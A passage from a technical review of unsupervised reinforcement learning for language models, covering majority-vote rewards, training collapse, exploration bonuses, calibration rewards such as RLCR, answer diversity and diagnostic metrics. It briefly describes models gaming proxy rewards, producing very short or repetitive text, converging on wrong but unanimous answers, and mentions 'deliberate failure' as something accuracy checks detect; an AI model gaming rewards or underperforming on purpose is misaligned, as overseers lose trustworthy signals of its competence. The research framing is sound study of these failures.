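In the example above, the gap between the leaders is ln(0.45/0.35), or about 0.25. If we ignore the third answer, the correct one has about a 12% chance of overtaking when η is 0.1 and less than a 0.01% chance when η is 0.01. Smaller steps average over more votes before either answer has a secure lead. Larger steps give the runner-up a better chance, whether it is correct or wrong.

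This simple law failed badly on language models, fitting the results only with a step size 12 to 40 times too large. Hwang and colleagues trace the failure to shared parameters, because lowering the probability of a third answer can also lower that of a leading answer. They measured these side effects before training and used them to simulate each run.

They tested the simulation on 500 ten-option questions per model from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, using two Qwen models and one Llama model, which ranged from 1 to 7 billion parameters. Although the simulation was not fitted to the results, its predictions of whether the initial leader would win were more accurate than those of a statistical model that was, with a Brier score lower by 0.057 to 0.084. The simulation's probabilities were not well calibrated for every model, but their ranking was good. In the runs that continued for 300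 steps, the models had settled on an answer to 1,792 questions and did not later change any of those answers.

Training on several questions together made the initial leader less likely to win. It won on 68% of questions when 64 of them shared parameters, compared with 83% when each question had its own run. The simulation had predicted 67% for the shared case. All these answers were single letters, so the results may not carry over to long written solutions.

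### Early gains and later collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, followed majority-vote training for much longer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, the model matched or beat the same model trained with true answers. Later, its majority-vote reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Since that reward is the agreement rate, any confidence estimate based on agreement would have risen as the model got worse.

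He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of answers per question and a penalty for moving away from the original model. These changes mostly affected when the collapse happened. Even with the most stable settings, it came after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

Sampling more answers made the collapse come sooner. It came within 180 steps with 32 answers per question and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass. A larger group identifies the leading answer more reliably, so training pushes the model towards that answer more consistently. When a question has two possible answers, one that the model gives 55% of the time wins the majority in 57% of three-sample votes and 71% of 31-sample votes.

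The collapse also took different forms under different rewards, none of which uses correct answers.

| Reward | Result of continued training |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Distance of the token probabilities from a uniform distribution | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Probability of the whole response | Very short responses |
| Low average entropy per token | Repetitive text |
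| High average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |

The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so shorter responses tend to score better. A per-token average removes that advantage, but a model can improve the average by adding predictable repetition.

He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using the average log-probability as the reward. The model's answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer, as the one-question theory predicts.

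The theory is harder to reconcile with He and colleagues' results on larger sets. Majority-vote training stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but it collapsed with 512 or more. Each step used 32 problems, so the model saw every problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about 38 times in the set of 512. Repetition alone therefore can't explain the collapse. In another run, they chose 32 problems on which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. The model converged on wrong answers to these problems, yet its scores on other mathematics tests improved.

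How soon the collapse came also depended on the model. In seven models trained with settings chosen to speed it up, the rewards stopped matching the true ones after 14 to 195 steps. The models that lasted longer generally gained more from ordinary training with true answers.

### Why more questions can cause collapse

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) explains the effect of dataset size by the parameters that questions share. In Ding's model, there are N questions with two possible answers each, and the log-odds of the first answer to question i are

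zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

The parameter uᵢ affects only question i, while v affects all the questions, with strength λ. It could represent a general preference for short answers or for a particular number. Let F(z) be the average push from the vote on one question, which for groups of three is proportional to p(1 − p)(2p − 1). The log-odds then change at the rate

(η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ² × (the average of F over all questions).

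The first term moves each question towards its leading answer. It shrinks as N grows, because each question appears in a smaller share of the updates. The second term moves all the questions in the same direction and doesn't shrink with N. It is zero if the leading answers are initially split evenly across questions, but sampling noise soon makes the split uneven. While the answers are undecided, with p between about 0.21 and 0.79, the votes amplify a small common shift. With more questions, each one stays undecided for longer, so the shift has more time to grow.

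Above a critical number of questions, the shift makes the model give the same answer to all of them. This number is roughly proportional to 1/λ², so doubling the shared influence λ divides it by about four. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and initial shares of 0.62 and 0.38, the critical number was about 536. Questions on which the model started out confident never collapsed to one shared answer.

Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. One version was built to cancel any push common to all its answers, and it never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias to its output, the collapse returned. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory could not reliably predict which networks would collapse. Predictions based on the initial network were right in 71% of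 cases, no better than always predicting collapse, although they ranked the networks well by risk.

An extra reward for using the two answers equally often overall stopped the network from giving the same answer to every input. Its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers began to follow another pattern unrelated to the task. Balanced answers therefore do not guarantee that the model is still solving the problem.

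### When wrong votes cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that shared parameters can also protect a model from wrong votes. Each update combines gradients from many questions. At the batch sizes they studied, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore has little effect on its own question, and the damage depends on whether many wrong votes push the parameters in the same direction.

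If the errors in the gradients point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their sum grows with the square root of the number of questions. The gradients from true answers share a direction, so their sum, the useful signal, eventually grows in proportion to the number of questions. With 100 times as many questions, the signal can grow a hundredfold while the error grows only tenfold. Errors that share a direction grow as fast as the signal, so a larger batch doesn't remove them.

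Random mistakes in the rewards show how this works. Suppose each true reward r, either 0 or 1, has a probability ε of being flipped. Its expected value becomes

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r.

Subtracting the group average removes the constant ε, so the expected update is 1 − 2ε times the correct one. With 30% of rewards flipped, the expected update is 40% of the correct size but points in the same direction.

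Wilson and colleagues compared updates calculated from majority votes with updates calculated from true answers on the same responses, for five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. On Qwen3-4B-Base, true-answer updates from two separate halves of the questions had a cosine of 0.606, while a vote-based update from one half and a true-answer update from the other had a cosine of 0.600. After a correction for sampling noise, the cosine between vote-based and true-answer updates was indistinguishable from 1 for all five models.

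The structure of the errors mattered more than their number. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the true rewards left the direction of the update unchanged, but flipping the same share by a rule that targeted long correct responses and short wrong ones ruined it.

In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the vote-based update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. This could also explain why He and colleagues' model improved on other tests while learning wrong answers to its 32 training problems.

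Wilson and colleagues excluded questions whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, because training with true answers produces no gradient for comparison on them. This removed 92 of the 256 questions in the main batch. The exclusion matters because majority-vote training can still reinforce a wrong answer when the samples are all wrong but not identical. In the end, the model trained with true answers had higher majority-vote accuracy on new questions, while majority-vote training mainly made single answers more consistent.

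### What decides whether errors add up

These results conflict less than they seem to. On a single question, the vote reinforces the answer that is already most common. When many questions share parameters, the outcome depends on whether their errors point in a common direction. Ding assumes that they do, but Wilson and colleagues looked for a common direction and did not find one.

The format of the answers may explain part of the difference. Multiple-choice questions reuse the same letters, so training a model towards "B" on one question can make "B" more likely on others. When Hwang and Hwang trained a model on 64 such questions, its answers to most of them converged on the same letter. Wilson and colleagues used mathematics problems with varied answers, where errors have less in common. None of these experiments changed only the answer format, so this remains a hypothesis.

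The length of training also matters. Wilson and colleagues measured individual updates at selected points, while the collapses that He and colleagues observed took up to a thousand steps. A common error too small to detect in one update could accumulate over hundreds. The useful signal may also weaken over time, because questions with unanimous votes stop contributing to the update, leaving only contested questions, where the majority is more likely to be wrong.

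Even if the vote-based updates make the model more accurate, agreement remains a good measure of confidence only if it rises in step with accuracy. If training raises agreement from 60% to 90% but accuracy only from 60% to 70%, the agreement rate overstates accuracy by 20 points.

### How much exploration prevents collapse?

Developers can try to prevent collapse by rewarding exploration, meaning anything that keeps the answers varied. Hwang and Hwang calculate how strong this has to be for a single question with n possible answers. They use the reward that pays each answer its current share, and add a pull of strength c towards giving all the answers equal probability. There are three regimes:

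- If c is below 1/n, only states dominated by one answer are stable.
- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), training always ends with equal probabilities, so the model no longer favours any answer.
- Between these values, both outcomes are stable and the starting point decides.

With ten answers, the boundaries for c are 0.10 and about 0.28. Between them, a leading answer with share M takes over unless c exceeds n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M), assuming the other answers are equally common and M is below one half. Exploration works best if it starts early, because the required c is 0.18 for a leader with a share of 0.2 and 0.27 for one with a share of 0.4. The boundaries also depend on the reward, and are about 0.36 and 0.77 for a majority vote among 16 samples.

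A bonus for rare answers can prevent collapse without making all answers equally likely. Suppose an answer that appears N times in a group of G gets a bonus of c × ln(G/N). Near collapse, a typical mixed group has G − 1 copies of the leading answer and one other answer. The leading answer's total reward is 1 + c ln(G/(G − 1)), and the other's is c ln G. The rare answer gets the higher reward if c ln(G − 1) is above 1, so c must be above 0.514 for groups of eight. If the program adds the bonus after GRPO has divided the rewards by their standard deviation, c has to be two to three times as large.

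Hwang and Hwang tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using 128 mathematics problems selected so that the model's initial leading answer was wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed if one answer made up at least 95% of the samples. After 200 steps without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the eligible problems had collapsed. Adding a bonus of c = 0.6 before the division reduced this to at most 2%, but adding the same bonus after the division didn't help.

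The bonus preserved correct answers among the model's samples but made any single sample less likely to be correct. At least one of 32 samples was correct on 71% of problems with the bonus and 56% without it, while a single sample was correct 37% of the time with the bonus and 48% without it. When a second model chose the best of 32 samples, accuracy was 57% with the bonus and 53% without it. The model had scored 60% by the same method before any of this training.

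Exploration of this kind can't correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that, on a single question, any method that treats all answers alike preserves their order, so the initial leader stays ahead. Exploration also doesn't make the agreement rate a reliable measure of confidence. In their runs with the bonus, the leading answer typically held 56% to 67% of the samples, and a stronger bonus lowered this share. The agreement rate therefore depended partly on a setting the researchers chose.

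### Fixed references and second voters

Another common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Its effect depends on whether the reference stays fixed. He and colleagues consider an objective that subtracts β times the model's KL divergence from the reference, a measure of how much their distributions differ. The best solution multiplies the reference probability of the majority answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to add to 1.

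With β = 1, this changes the shares in the three-answer example from 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 to 0.69, 0.20 and 0.11. If the reference stays fixed, further rounds lead to the same shares. If each round uses the latest model as its reference, each round applies the factor again, and the wrong answer reaches 99% after five rounds. He et al. prove that this second process converges to a single answer if the majority answer never changes. A fixed reference prevents this collapse, but the vote still lowers accuracy from 35% to 20%.

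The penalty also has to be strong enough. He et al. tried β = 0.005, which would make the factor e²⁰⁰, so even with a fixed reference the model could collapse almost completely. GRPO rescales rewards, which changes the exact figure, but in their experiment the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

In *Co-RL*, Yang and colleagues instead take the vote from a second model. Two models with separate parameters answer each question, and each is rewarded for matching the other's majority answer. With two possible answers and equal learning rates, both models converge to the correct answer if their initial probabilities of giving it add up to more than 1, and to the wrong answer if the sum is below 1. A model that starts out right 35% of the time can therefore learn the correct answer if its partner starts out right more than 65% of the time.

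The method works best when the models make different mistakes. When two models came from different families, exactly one of them was right on about 30% of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 19% to 25% for pairs from the same family or two runs of one model. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on seven tests of mathematics, coding and science.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Average accuracy |
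|---|---|
| None | 50.4% |
| Its own majority vote | 54.9% |
| Votes from Qwen2.5-3B as a one-way teacher | 55.8% |
| Mutual votes with Qwen2.5-3B | 57.4% |
| True answers | 57.9% |
| Mutual votes with Llama-3.1-8B, one model seeing rephrased questions | 58.3% |

Mutual training with the 3-billion-parameter model worked better than using it only as a teacher, probably because the smaller model's votes also improved, with its accuracy rising from 42.1% to 47.8%. A moving target can therefore be more useful than a fixed one if it becomes more accurate. But the second model is not an external check like an answer key. If both models favour the same wrong answer, training reinforces the mistake, and their agreement can reach 100% with an accuracy of zero.

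## Does calibration training reduce the diversity of answers?

Calibration training rewards accurate confidence, which a model can achieve whether its answers vary or are all the same. Majority-vote training, by contrast, narrows a model's answers because it rewards agreement.

Part of the confusion comes from two uses of the word "calibration". Confidence is calibrated when it matches the success rate. Some researchers also call a model's distribution of answers calibrated when it matches a distribution of valid answers. If a model is calibrated in this second sense and is asked for a random digit, it gives each digit a tenth of the time.

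Suppose that among patients with the same symptoms, 50% have one illness, 30% have a second and 20% have a third. A model that always names the first illness with a confidence of 0.5 is right half the time, but it never mentions the other two. A second model names each illness as often as it occurs, with a matching confidence of 0.5, 0.3 or 0.2, and is right only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). Both models are perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of zero.

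### The pull towards the most probable answer

RLCR gives a higher average reward to the first model, which always names the first illness. An answer with honestly stated confidence p earns p² on average, so the first model earns 0.25 and the varied model earns 0.16. The first model's advantage follows from RLCR's theorem, under which the most probable answer earns the highest expected reward. But rewarding correctness alone also favours the first model, with 0.50 against 0.38. The confidence term therefore doesn't create the incentive to give a single answer, though it can change the strength of that incentive.

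In policy-gradient training, the difference between two answers' average rewards determines how fast the ratio of their probabilities changes. The table gives these rewards for the three illnesses.

| Reward | First illness | Second | Third | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| RLCR, confidence of 0.9 on every answer | 0.09 | −0.27 | −0.45 | 0.36 |
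| RLCR, honest confidence | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

When a model states the same confidence q for two answers with probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being correct, their expected rewards under RLCR differ by 2q(p₁ − p₂). At q = 0.9, this is 1.8 times the difference under a correctness-only reward. Once the model's stated confidence in each answer matches its probability of being correct, the difference becomes p₁² − p₂², or (p₁ − p₂)(p₁ + p₂). If only one answer can be right, p₁ + p₂ is at most 1, so the difference is no larger than under the correctness-only reward. RLCR could therefore reduce the diversity of an overconfident model's answers faster at first and more slowly later.

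The result changes when several answers can be right at once. If two answers are acceptable with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, their expected rewards differ by 0.32 under honest RLCR and by 0.20 under correctness alone. These calculations assume that training doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, and they ignore the effects of shared weights.

An RLCR model that still gives varied answers can also convey the distribution through its confidences. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer, and added the averages. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. The totals for RLCR clustered around 1 on HotpotQA. They were often above 1 on two other datasets, but still closer to 1 than the totals for models trained only on correctness.

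Calibration can require diversity if a method measures confidence from the distribution of the model's answers, as the semantic-level reward described earlier does. The model that always names the first illness has an agreement rate of 1 but a success rate of 0.5, so it is overconfident by this measure. The varied model is calibrated because it gives its most common answer half the time and that answer is right half the time.

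### Diversity with and without a confidence reward

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B separately with correctness-only rewards and with RLCR, then sampled three responses to each question. The tasks were medical diagnosis (where several diagnoses can count as correct), HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, and short programming problems. They counted two programs as different if their parsed structures differed.

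| Task | Distinct answers, correctness only | Distinct answers, RLCR | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 62% | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| HotpotQA | 59% | 62% | 19% | 17% |
| Programming | 70% | 71% | 29% | 27% |

The only clear drop in diversity was on diagnosis, where more than one answer can be right and the calculation above allows RLCR to have a stronger effect. RLCR was also more accurate on that task, which may itself have made its answers less varied. The prompts differed too, because RLCR's included instructions for the model to analyse its uncertainty and mention approaches that might lead to other answers. This comparison therefore doesn't establish that the confidence term reduces diversity.

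### Training a model to list several answers

Puri and colleagues also extended RLCR so that one response contains K different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score:

Σ cᵢ − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²,

where cᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 otherwise. With K = 1, this is ordinary RLCR. With K = 3, the best response to the example lists all three illnesses with confidences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model could give exactly the same list every time, since the variety is now within each response instead of between samples.

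Two format rules support this behaviour. A response with duplicate answers earns nothing, and on questions with one correct answer, a response whose confidences add up to more than 1 loses a separate reward for correct formatting. Distinct answers are therefore partly a result of the rules, and how many of the listed answers are correct is a better test of the training. The scoring scale differs between tasks, so the figures below are comparable only within a row.

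| Task | Single-answer RLCR, three samples | Single-answer RLCR, asked for three answers | Multi-answer RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| HotpotQA | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Programming | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.38 |

When asked for three answers, the single-answer model gave almost entirely distinct ones on diagnosis and HotpotQA, so its training had not removed its ability to produce alternatives. On diagnosis, however, fewer of those alternatives were correct. The multi-answer model used an average of 510 tokens to give three diagnoses, compared with 1,378 for three separate responses, but its first diagnosis was less accurate, at 43% compared with 55%.

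Multi-answer RLCR calibrated the first answer about as well as the single-answer version on diagnosis (ECE of 0.01 versus 0.02), but worse on HotpotQA (0.31 versus 0.13). The multi-answer model's confidences tended to add up to 1, even though fewer than 30% of its HotpotQA lists contained the right answer. Puri and colleagues found that exploration during training did not overcome this tendency. It resembles the confidence prior described earlier, in which a model rarely outputs the confidence values it needs to learn.

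Longer lists contained more correct diagnoses. In a version trained without confidences, increasing the list length K from 2 to 5 lowered the share of answers that were correct from 78% to 62%, but raised the number of correct answers from about 1.6 to 3.1. Puri and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Ante Wang, Weizhi Ma and Yang Liu, which extends RLCR to stated probability distributions over sets of answers and focuses on the calibration of those distributions.

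### A reward that matches a distribution

A different reward can lead training to a model that gives varied answers, even if the model is never asked for a list. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) study a model that assigns a probability to each of a question's fixed options. In one version, training samples an option and rewards it with its correctness minus the probability the model gave it.

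Let π(a) be the model's probability for option a, and d(a) the probability that a is correct. The average policy-gradient update is then

Σ π(a)[d(a) − π(a)] ∇log π(a) = Σ [d(a) − π(a)] ∇π(a) = −½ ∇ Σ [π(a) − d(a)]².

The final sum is the Brier score over all the options, so training moves the whole distribution π towards d. If the model always names the first illness, that answer earns 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 on average, while the second illness would earn 0.3. When the model's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, every option earns zero on average, so training stops moving the distribution.

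This works only because the update treats the reward as a fixed number and passes no gradient through it. Maximizing the average reward itself, including its dependence on π, would lead to probabilities of about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.27, which are too even. The matching distribution is therefore the stable solution, although it does not maximize the average reward.

Gan and colleagues tested the reward on 10,027 decisions after brief supervised training. They sampled 32 options per question at each stage of the model's computation and subtracted the average reward, which changes only the size of the update. They did not divide by the standard deviation, because with two options the division would discard information about how far the stated probability was from the outcome. The table compares this training with fully supervised training on a proper scoring rule.

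| Measure | Supervised training | Correctness minus stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| ECE | 0.093 | 0.076 |
| Firm answers to questions without enough evidence | 17.5% | 21.6% |

The difference in accuracy was within the uncertainty, and ECE was lower in all three runs. However, the model was worse at recognizing missing evidence, and ECE here tests only the probability of the top option. These results show that the reward can train useful probabilities, but they do not directly test diversity.

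The reward is harder to apply to free text, because the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. A training program could estimate that probability from the answer's share of a group of samples. The reward would then subtract this share, whereas agreement-based rewards add it.

Even a distribution-matching reward doesn't always preserve diversity. If a training question has one fixed answer and the model can learn it, the target distribution puts all its probability on that answer. Answers stay varied when the model can't distinguish cases that have different outcomes, as with the patients in the example.

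### Lost diversity in finished models

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, trace the loss of diversity to the probabilities of individual tokens in 14 language models. They give the example of GPT-5.5, which repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. They distinguish two faults. Order miscalibration means some invalid tokens rank above valid ones. Shape miscalibration means the model's probabilities are not proportional to the number of valid continuations that follow each token.

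Validity here is the total probability of valid responses, and diversity is the effective number of valid responses divided by the number possible. Raising the sampling temperature spreads probability more widely, but much of it goes to invalid tokens. Filters that keep only high-ranking tokens help only if the valid tokens rank first and the cutoff falls right after the last valid one.

The loss of diversity accumulates over a response. Suppose each position has two valid tokens, which the model ranks highest, and each token is a tenth as likely as the one ranked above it. About 1% of the probability then goes to invalid tokens. The effective number of valid choices is 1.36 out of 2, so diversity is 68%. After ten such positions, validity is still about 90%, but diversity has fallen to 2%. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that when probabilities decline in this way, requiring high validity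 makes diversity fall exponentially with the number of positions that offer a choice.

Both faults appeared in their experiments. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named random US states, a filter given only the number of valid tokens could reach full validity and full diversity, so the ranking was sound and the fault was in the shape. In open-ended writing, they used another model to judge which tokens could lead to valid text. Restricting only the first two tokens to those choices raised a measure of differences in meaning from 0.25 to 0.40, while the best rank-based filter reached 0.33.

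These experiments don't show that confidence training causes either fault. The researchers say their use of "calibration" is not directly related to confidence calibration. In their sense, a better-calibrated shape is more diverse by definition. They also leave the effects of different training stages to future work.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) studies a different kind of calibration, in which the entropy of a model's own text should match its average loss on human text. It reports that all current methods of correcting a mismatch reduce diversity, but gives theoretical evidence that this trade-off is avoidable. Its findings don't show whether training a model to state its chance of being right also reduces diversity.

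Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, argue that confident errors and uniform answers are both forms of miscalibration. They distinguish four kinds:

- **Probabilistic:** samples don't follow a distribution specified in the prompt.
- **Semantic:** confidence doesn't match correctness.
- **Distributional:** answers underrepresent the range of valid responses.
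- **Metacognitive:** the model misjudges its own competence, for example when deciding whether to use a tool.

This framework helps specify what a model's output should match, but it doesn't imply that correcting one mismatch corrects another. The model that always names the first illness has no semantic miscalibration but severe distributional miscalibration. Hu and colleagues describe the framework as diagnostic rather than causal. They also cite research in which successive stages of alignment training, from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimization, reduced diversity. Rewarding only correctness can increase overconfidence and favour a single answer, so overconfidence and low diversity can appear together without either causing the other.

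### When people's preferences set the target

Questions of taste have no answer key, so a distribution of valid answers has to come from another source, such as people's choices. Those choices can change as people see more of a model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which users choose among a model's outputs, a new model is trained on those choices, and users' preferences move towards the features of the new model's outputs.

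If all the training data comes from these choices, the model's output distribution can stay the same only if users equally value every output the model still produces. Wei and colleagues prove that, for any single output, the loop can end with the model producing only that output and users' preferences fully aligned with it. If one output starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and users' preferences, the loop converges to it. This happens even with unlimited data, unlike the random loss of variety from small samples.

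Suppose a model writes in two unrelated styles, A and B, and uses A 55% of the time. Users score A 0.1 higher than B, and each round of selection multiplies the odds of A by the exponential of that difference. If preferences stay fixed, A's share reaches 77% after ten rounds. If preferences move halfway towards the model's output in each round, it reaches 99%. In the end state, the model matches its users' preferences exactly but has no diversity.

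Reference data from outside the loop can prevent this. Wei and colleagues prove that with a large enough share of reference data, the loop approaches the same end state from any starting point. In the two-style example, if the reference data is split evenly between A and B, a reference share above one third returns the model to an even split. With 20% reference data, the style that starts ahead settles at about 81%. The other style keeps about 19%, which is above its guaranteed minimum of 10% (the 20% reference share multiplied by the style's 50% share of the reference data).

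The general proof gives a much more conservative limit than this example. With the same strength of user choice, its bound on the loop's sensitivity guarantees convergence only when the model generates less than 1% of the training data. Wei and colleagues also give a method for choosing reference data that preserves a required level of diversity at the lowest cost. They tested their results on image generators and on GPT-2 trained on news text.

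Models can also learn from one another's selected outputs. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analyse two such models with fixed user preferences, under the same kinds of conditions as the retraining theorem of Perdomo and colleagues. They prove that two models with identical constants converge when each model's contraction factor is below one quarter, whereas for a single model a factor below 1 is enough. A sufficiently large share of real data meets the requirement. Even when the models converge, training one on more of the outputs that people selected can make its final answers match its own users' preferences less closely, because this also changes the other model and the data that comes back from it.

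## Which measurements tell convergence from collapse?

When training no longer changes a model, its confidence may be accurate, or the model may have reached a degenerate fixed point where its confidence or answers carry no useful information. Expected calibration error (ECE) can be zero in both cases.

### Constant confidence

Suppose a model has a success rate of 0.9 on half of its questions and 0.1 on the other half. If it always outputs a confidence of 0.5, its ECE is zero. If it instead outputs 0.9 on the first half and 0.1 on the second, its ECE is still zero, but its AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.90 and its Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.09.

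A standard decomposition of the Brier score accounts for the difference:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + m(1 − m).

Here m is overall accuracy, and the calibration error is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over confidence levels. Resolution, which ECE does not measure, is the variance of accuracy across those levels. It is zero for the constant report and 0.4² = 0.16 for the informative one.

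Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested small Qwen2.5 models on 842 factual and mathematical questions. Recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among ten sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070), but it had half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). In nine of ten model-dataset combinations, the recalibrated confidence never exceeded 0.5.

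Policy-gradient training can leave a model stating the same confidence for every question, because it can't reinforce a confidence that the model never states. Constant confidence is therefore a fixed point, even though other reports would score better. Supervised training on measured success rates can still move the model away from it.

Partial collapse is easy to miss. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training with only the supervised stage, CalibSFT, lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE on general reasoning tests from 0.469 to 0.255, an apparent improvement, but it also lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612.

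### Five measurements and four cases

Five measurements together separate the main failures.

| Measurement | Failure it can detect |
|---|---|
| Confidence against a freshly sampled target, question by question | Confidence that doesn't fit the current model |
| Confidence against the target from an earlier version | Lag |
| Accuracy according to an answer key | Agreement on wrong answers, or deliberate failure |
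| Discrimination (AUROC) | Constant confidence |
| Entropy of the sampled answers | Loss of diversity |

Sampling noise in fresh targets inflates the average squared gap between them and the model's confidence. Subtracting r(1 − r)/(n − 1) from each question's squared gap removes this bias, where n is the number of answers per question and r is the measured success rate.

To see how to use the measurements together, suppose every question has two possible answers. Before training, the model's success rate is 0.6 on half of the questions and 0.1 on the rest. In the first three cases below, training raises the success rate on the first half to 0.9. In the fourth, a majority-vote reward trains the model to give the same answer every time it sees a question, right on the first half and wrong on the second, and the model learns to state its agreement rate. The gaps are averages over questions,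 measured against the target each model trained on.

| Case | Stated confidence | Gap to fresh target | Gap to old target | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy convergence | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 | 50% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Lag | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.15 | 0 | 50% | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Constant confidence | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
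| Unanimous answers, half of them wrong | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Accuracy is the same in all four cases, up from 35% before training, so it can't distinguish convergence from collapse here. The unanimous model matches its fresh target perfectly, and we can tell that its confidence is 50 points too high only by checking the answer key. The Brier score ranks the cases sensibly (0.09, 0.135, 0.25 and 0.50) but doesn't identify the cause.

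Entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.47 bits even in the healthy case, because the model gives the right answer more consistently, so falling entropy alone isn't a sign of collapse. The 95% threshold that Hwang and Hwang use to identify collapsed questions also counts questions that the model has learned to answer.

Developers also need to measure how answers vary between questions. In the collapse Ding describes, the model gives the same answer to every question. Entropy within each question is then zero, as it is for any unanimous model, but so is the entropy of the answers pooled over all questions. By contrast, a unanimous model that gives each answer to half the questions on a two-answer test has a pooled entropy of one bit.

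The timing of the measurement also matters. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), rewards for accurate predictions caused language-model agents to collapse, but their entropy later rose again, so a single late entropy reading could make a collapsed agent look healthy. The paper's warning rule requires three signs at the same time: a fall in entropy, near-perfect predictions and episodes close to the maximum length. It flagged three new collapses 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. Early warning was valuable because nothing the researchers tried after a collapse, including gradually removing the prediction reward, revived the agent.

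ECE can also improve with no change in confidence. Ma and colleagues note that it may fall simply because accuracy rises. If a model's confidence is always 0.9 on every question while its accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.8, its ECE drops from 0.4 to 0.1. Their alternative, positive calibration error, counts only the confidence levels at which confidence exceeds accuracy, but it drops by the same amount in this example. The gap between the model's confidence and the old target of 0.5 is still 0.4, which shows that the improvement came from accuracy.

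All these comparisons require the same prompt at every stage. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number, as a verbal label and as a choice between answering and passing, and the correlations between formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. Even when a model stated a confidence of 90 or more, it passed 27% of the time in a quiz where answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above two thirds.

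### Estimating feedback strength from three rounds

The five measurements describe the model's current state but not where further retraining would take it. Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to predict this if retraining follows the update a + bq exactly. The constant a cancels when one round is subtracted from the next, so

b = (q₂ − q₁)/(q₁ − q₀), a = q₁ − bq₀, and the stable value is a/(1 − b).

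For the sequence 0.9, 0.65, 0.525, the changes are −0.25 and −0.125. Their ratio gives b = 0.5, so a = 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.2 and the stable value is a/(1 − b) = 0.4. The method also works when retraining doesn't converge. The sequence 0.6, 0.65, 0.725 gives b = 1.5 and a stable value of 0.5, even though each round moves further away from it.

When many questions share the same feedback strength, Hardt pools them by multiplying each question's first change by its second, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared first changes. If the loss includes the penalty λq², the result must be multiplied by 1 + λ.

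Noise is the most serious practical problem, because Hardt's result assumes exact values. If the third value in the first sequence is measured as 0.575 instead of 0.525, the estimated limit is 0.54. If it is measured as 0.475, the estimate is 0.07. An error of 0.05 is typical even with 100 sampled answers. Pooling many questions doesn't help once the model is close to its stable point, because only noise still moves the confidence there. For the one-dimensional update with independent noise in each round, the pooled estimate then approaches −(1 − b)/2, so a true feedback strength of b = 0.5 would appear as −0.25, with the wrong sign.

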